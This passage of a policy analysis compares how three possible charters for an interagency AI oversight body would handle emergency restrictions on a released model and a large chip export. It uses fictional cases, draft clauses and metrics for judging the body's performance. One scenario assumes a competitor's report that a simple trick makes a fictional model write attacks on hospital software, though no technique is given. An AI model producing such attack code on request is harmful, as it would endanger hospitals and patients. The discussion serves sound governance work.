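These protections have not kept the orders short. A violation can count as imminent because it is likely, even if nobody knows when it would happen, and the rule sets no limit on renewals. The Bureau of Industry and Security cut off Mahan Airways, an Iranian carrier, for 180 days in March 2008 and was still renewing the order in 2024. In 2023 the Bureau also began allowing renewals of up to a year for repeated violations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Mahan may well deserve this, since officials found that its apparent violations had continued, but an AI developer under the same rule could spend years under a nominally temporary order.

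The Securities and Exchange Commission once used a much shorter limit in the same way. It could suspend trading in a stock for ten days without a hearing, and in 1975 and 1976 it issued 37 consecutive orders against one Canadian company. A shareholder challenged the orders, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the commission could not keep renewing a suspension because of a single set of circumstances, even if it reconsidered the need every ten days. The ruling interpreted one securities statute, so an AI charter's drafter would have to write a similar limit into the text.

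CFIUS's 2018 order to Qualcomm, an American chip maker, is an example of a narrow order. Qualcomm was resisting a takeover by Broadcom of Singapore and asked the committee in January to review the bid, according to the National Law Review. Treasury later filed its own notice to widen the review. On 4 March, two days before shareholders were due to vote on Broadcom's board candidates, the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone the meeting for 30 days, as Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom/Qualcomm Fight* recounts. The next day, CFIUS's *Modification of Interim Order* (2018) let Qualcomm open the meeting if it adjourned at once without voting. President Trump blocked the takeover on 12 March, and the White House's *Presidential Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm* (2018) replaced the interim order.

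The 2018 order stopped one vote while both companies kept trading, and officials could correct its wording within a day. The case began with a request from a company that wanted to defeat the bid. An AI body can also accept information from an interested party, as long as officials investigate it themselves.

Under *Part 2 Remedies* of Britain's 2021 investment act, a minister's interim orders must be necessary and proportionate, as final orders must. An interim order lapses when the minister makes a final decision. It must normally include reasons and instructions for requesting a change, and the minister must consider any such request as soon as practicable.

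### A competitor's warning about a released model

Harrowgate, a fictional developer, releases a hosted model called Heron. Six days later Castlemoor, which sells a competing model, tells the Commerce Secretary that a simple trick makes Heron write attacks on hospital software. Commerce and Defense want to suspend the model. Homeland Security wants hospitals to keep using it to find flaws in their own software, and Energy sees no reason to act yet.

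Government testers can reproduce Castlemoor's demonstration in a day, but comparing Heron with other public models takes them until day 9. The comparison matters because a bypass is less serious if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. More than 100 security experts made that argument about Anthropic's models in June 2026, writing that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). Castlemoor's warning could therefore prove serious if only Heron can write the attacks, or exaggerated if other models can too.

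Under the consensus charter, Homeland Security objects on day 1 and Heron stays fully available, because even a temporary suspension needs everyone's agreement. The members may agree after seeing the results on day 9. If they don't, the review runs to day 45 and an investigation to day 90, and the President has until day 105. The members could refer the case to the President sooner, since the U.S. Code lets CFIUS do so at any point.

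Under the chair charter, the chair hears all four members by phone and suspends Heron on day 3. Homeland Security and Energy appeal by day 8, and the assistant secretaries have until day 19 to vote. If they split two to two, the suspension stands with no end date. Department heads could hear a second appeal by day 35, and a losing member would have until day 40 to go to the President.

Under the majority charter, testers reproduce the trick on day 1, and Commerce and Defense sign a 14-day restriction. Harrowgate must block requests for attack code, except from verified defenders, but Heron otherwise keeps working. The case goes to deputy secretaries on day 11. If the warning was serious, Homeland Security casts the third vote and the restriction continues to day 28, which gives Harrowgate time to build a better filter and the members time to hold a hearing. If the warning was exaggerated,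 the restriction lapses on day 14.

| | Consensus charter | Chair charter | Majority charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a restriction | Any member, unless the President overrides it | The chair, or three members on appeal | Any three members at first, any two at renewal |
| Who must produce evidence | Members that want a restriction; the others only if talks fail | Members that want a restriction, then those that appeal | The two members that sign, before it starts |
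| When the emergency stage ends | Day 105 at the latest | Day 40, plus the President's time | Day 14, or day 28 if renewed |
| If the warning is serious | The attacks could remain available until day 105 | They stop on day 3 | They stop on day 1 for unverified users |
| If it is exaggerated | Users lose nothing | Users could lose Heron until day 19 or later | Most users lose one function for up to 14 days |
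| Likelier error | Leaving a dangerous model in use | Suspending a harmless one | Restoring a dangerous one too early |

Under the chair charter, the more likely error depends on who the chair is. Here Commerce raised the alarm and appointed the chair, but a chair who thought Commerce was overreacting could have taken no action against a dangerous model. Most of the majority charter's advantage comes from its emergency power, which a drafter could add to either of the other charters.

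Requiring a second signature is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because department heads all work for the same President. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reported that the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the White House chief of staff met about Anthropic's model the day after Amazon raised its concerns. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Commerce could probably have found a second department to sign that afternoon. Having to write down the evidence and accept an end date would have constrained Commerce more.

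Under the renewal rule, an unsafe model would return to full use on day 14 if Energy and Homeland Security remained unconvinced by sound test results. That may be tolerable for a model that helps with software attacks, which defenders can sometimes patch against. For a model that helps people make pathogens, the charter could let two votes renew the restriction.

### Fifty thousand chips for a foreign cloud company

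Awan Selatan, a fictional Malaysian company, wants 50,000 Nvidia H200s for a new data centre. Commerce wants the sale, and State wants good relations with Malaysia. Defense objects because one tenant may have a Chinese parent company. It can cite a May 2026 report carried by GMA Network, in which an industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had reached Chinese companies' overseas units. The estimate comes from one anonymous source, but Defense needs little evidence to justify checking the tenant.

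The November 2026 rule already limits how much computing such a tenant could rent. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre provides "significant" computing to Chinese-headquartered companies if it supplies them with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. At the H200's published speed, a tenant could reach that threshold by renting about 760 chips, or 1.5% of Awan Selatan's order.

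Energy will support the sale if Awan Selatan receives 10,000 chips first and the rest only after an inspection, keeps its Chinese-owned tenants below the threshold, and hands over its rental records each month. The January rule on chip sales to China set similar terms, including safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

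Under the consensus charter, Defense's concern sends the case to an investigation on day 45. Energy gets its conditions, and Defense insists on a ban on Chinese-owned tenants. If Awan Selatan agrees by day 90, the sale goes ahead. Otherwise, the President decides by day 105.

Under the chair charter, Commerce refers the application by day 9, the departments answer by day 39, and the chair approves the sale on day 53. If the licence includes Energy's conditions, Defense appeals by day 58 and loses the assistant secretaries' vote three to one by day 69. If the chair leaves the conditions out, Energy joins Defense, the vote is tied, and the unconditional approval still stands. The dispute could go to department heads, who have until day 85, and to the President by day 90.

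Under the majority charter, chip cases get 60 days, twice as long as model releases, so that officials can check the buyer. Members file their findings by day 28 and vote by day 34. The sale fails two to two without conditions and passes three to one with them. Defense has until day 38 to appeal to the deputy secretaries and would need one ally to win. The deputies vote by day 48, and the department heads have until day 60 to settle any second appeal.

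| | Consensus charter | Chair charter | Majority charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the sale | Any member, unless the President overrides it | The chair, or three members on appeal | Any two members |
| Who must produce evidence | Defense and Energy, for their concerns and conditions | Defense, for its objection; supporters need not give reasons | All four, before they see one another's findings |
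| Latest end | Day 105 | Day 90, plus the President's time | Day 60 |
| Likelier error | Refusing or delaying a harmless sale | Approving a dangerous one | Approving a sale on conditions that fail |

Requiring consensus preserved the status quo in both cases, so the suspect model stayed available and the chips were held up. Preserving the status quo is cautious only if the risky step has not already happened.

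The charter also affects whose concerns Commerce has to address. Under consensus, it must satisfy Defense, the most worried member. Under majority vote, it can reach agreement with Energy and ignore Defense, even if Defense knows more about the tenant. Defense would then do best to show Energy its evidence before the vote.

Delivering the chips in stages matters more here than any emergency power, since revoking the licence would not bring back chips already in Malaysia. If the inspection after the first 10,000 goes badly, officials can still withhold the other 40,000.

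### Sample clauses

These clauses are original drafting for the majority charter. The trigger clause should prevent a competitor's complaint from restricting a model by itself.

> Two members may jointly restrict a released model if a government tester has reproduced the reported problem. Each must find in writing that the model probably gives users a dangerous ability and that waiting for a full vote would risk serious harm. Within two days, they must give the developer their findings and disclose any commercial interest of the person who complained.

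The test does not require a comparison with other models, because that comparison is not ready until day 9. The members should have it before they vote on renewal.

The voting clause has to cover ties and absences.

> A licence, a first release or a lasting restriction needs three of the four votes, so a tie defeats the proposal. A member that files no position by the deadline loses its vote on that case, and the proposal then needs a majority of the remaining members.

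If Energy stayed silent on Awan Selatan, Commerce and State could approve the sale by two votes to one, so Energy would have a strong reason to answer on time.

A dissent is more useful if it gives the other members something to investigate.

> Any member that votes in the minority must give its reasons in writing within two days and state what evidence would change its vote. Officials who hear an appeal must receive the dissent in full.

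The expiry clause borrows the Supreme Court's objection to repeated orders on the same facts.

> An emergency restriction ends after 14 days. Three members may renew it once, for up to 14 more days, if they have relevant evidence that they lacked when it began. Any longer restriction needs a hearing for the developer and a final vote. Members may not impose a new emergency restriction on the same facts.

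The last clause covers remedies short of a ban.

Members must choose the least restrictive measure that would adequately reduce the risk. Before suspending a model, they must consider closer monitoring, blocking one kind of request, and limiting access to verified users. Before refusing a chip export, they must consider staged deliveries, limits on tenants, and inspections. Each condition must state how an inspector could tell that the company had broken it.

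The final sentence is meant to prevent vague promises. According to DW, Commerce lifted the June restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to "proactively detect and address security risks". An inspector would struggle to tell when a company had broken that promise. A condition that Chinese-owned tenants use fewer than 760 chips in total is much easier to check.

### Measuring a working body

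Even a well-drafted charter can work badly, and Congress or an inspector general would need figures to notice. For the first three measures in the table, a very low or very high figure can be a bad sign.

| Measure | What a bad reading looks like |
|---|---|
| Split decisions, as a share of all decisions | Close to zero for years, which may mean that members have stopped objecting; or a steep rise, which may mean that the policy is unclear |
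| Appeals, as a share of split decisions | Almost none, although the chair often overrules a majority; or nearly all, so that the first level settles nothing |
| Reversals, as a share of appeals | None over several years; or more than half, which suggests poor first decisions or political interference |
| Conditions changed after agreement | Any change made without telling the member that asked for the condition |
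| Emergency restrictions renewed | Nearly all of them, especially with the same reasons copied from one order to the next |
| Cases past the deadline, by department | One department causes most of the delay, or delays only one kind of case |
| Decisions that an outside office directed | Any that the published record attributes to the members alone |

Changed conditions should be easy to count. The CFIUS statute already requires the lead agency to report any material change to a condition to the committee, the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General. An AI body could copy that duty and also require the lead agency to report to the member that proposed the condition.

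Outside direction is harder to detect unless officials admit it, as they sometimes do. In November 2026, BIS announced that its new rule on remote access was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. A President is entitled to direct policy in this way, but someone judging BIS by that rule would need to know who wrote it.

If a body normally reverses one appeal in five, it has about an 11% chance of reversing none of ten appeals. Congress should therefore look at several years of appeals together before concluding that they are a formality.

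None of these figures shows whether the decisions were right. A body could have few splits, prompt appeals and no missed deadlines while approving dangerous sales. Independent testers could check a random sample of approvals and refusals a year later, using evidence that has emerged since. Approvals are easier to check, because inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. For refusals, the testers could find out whether the buyer got similar chips elsewhere and what it did with them.
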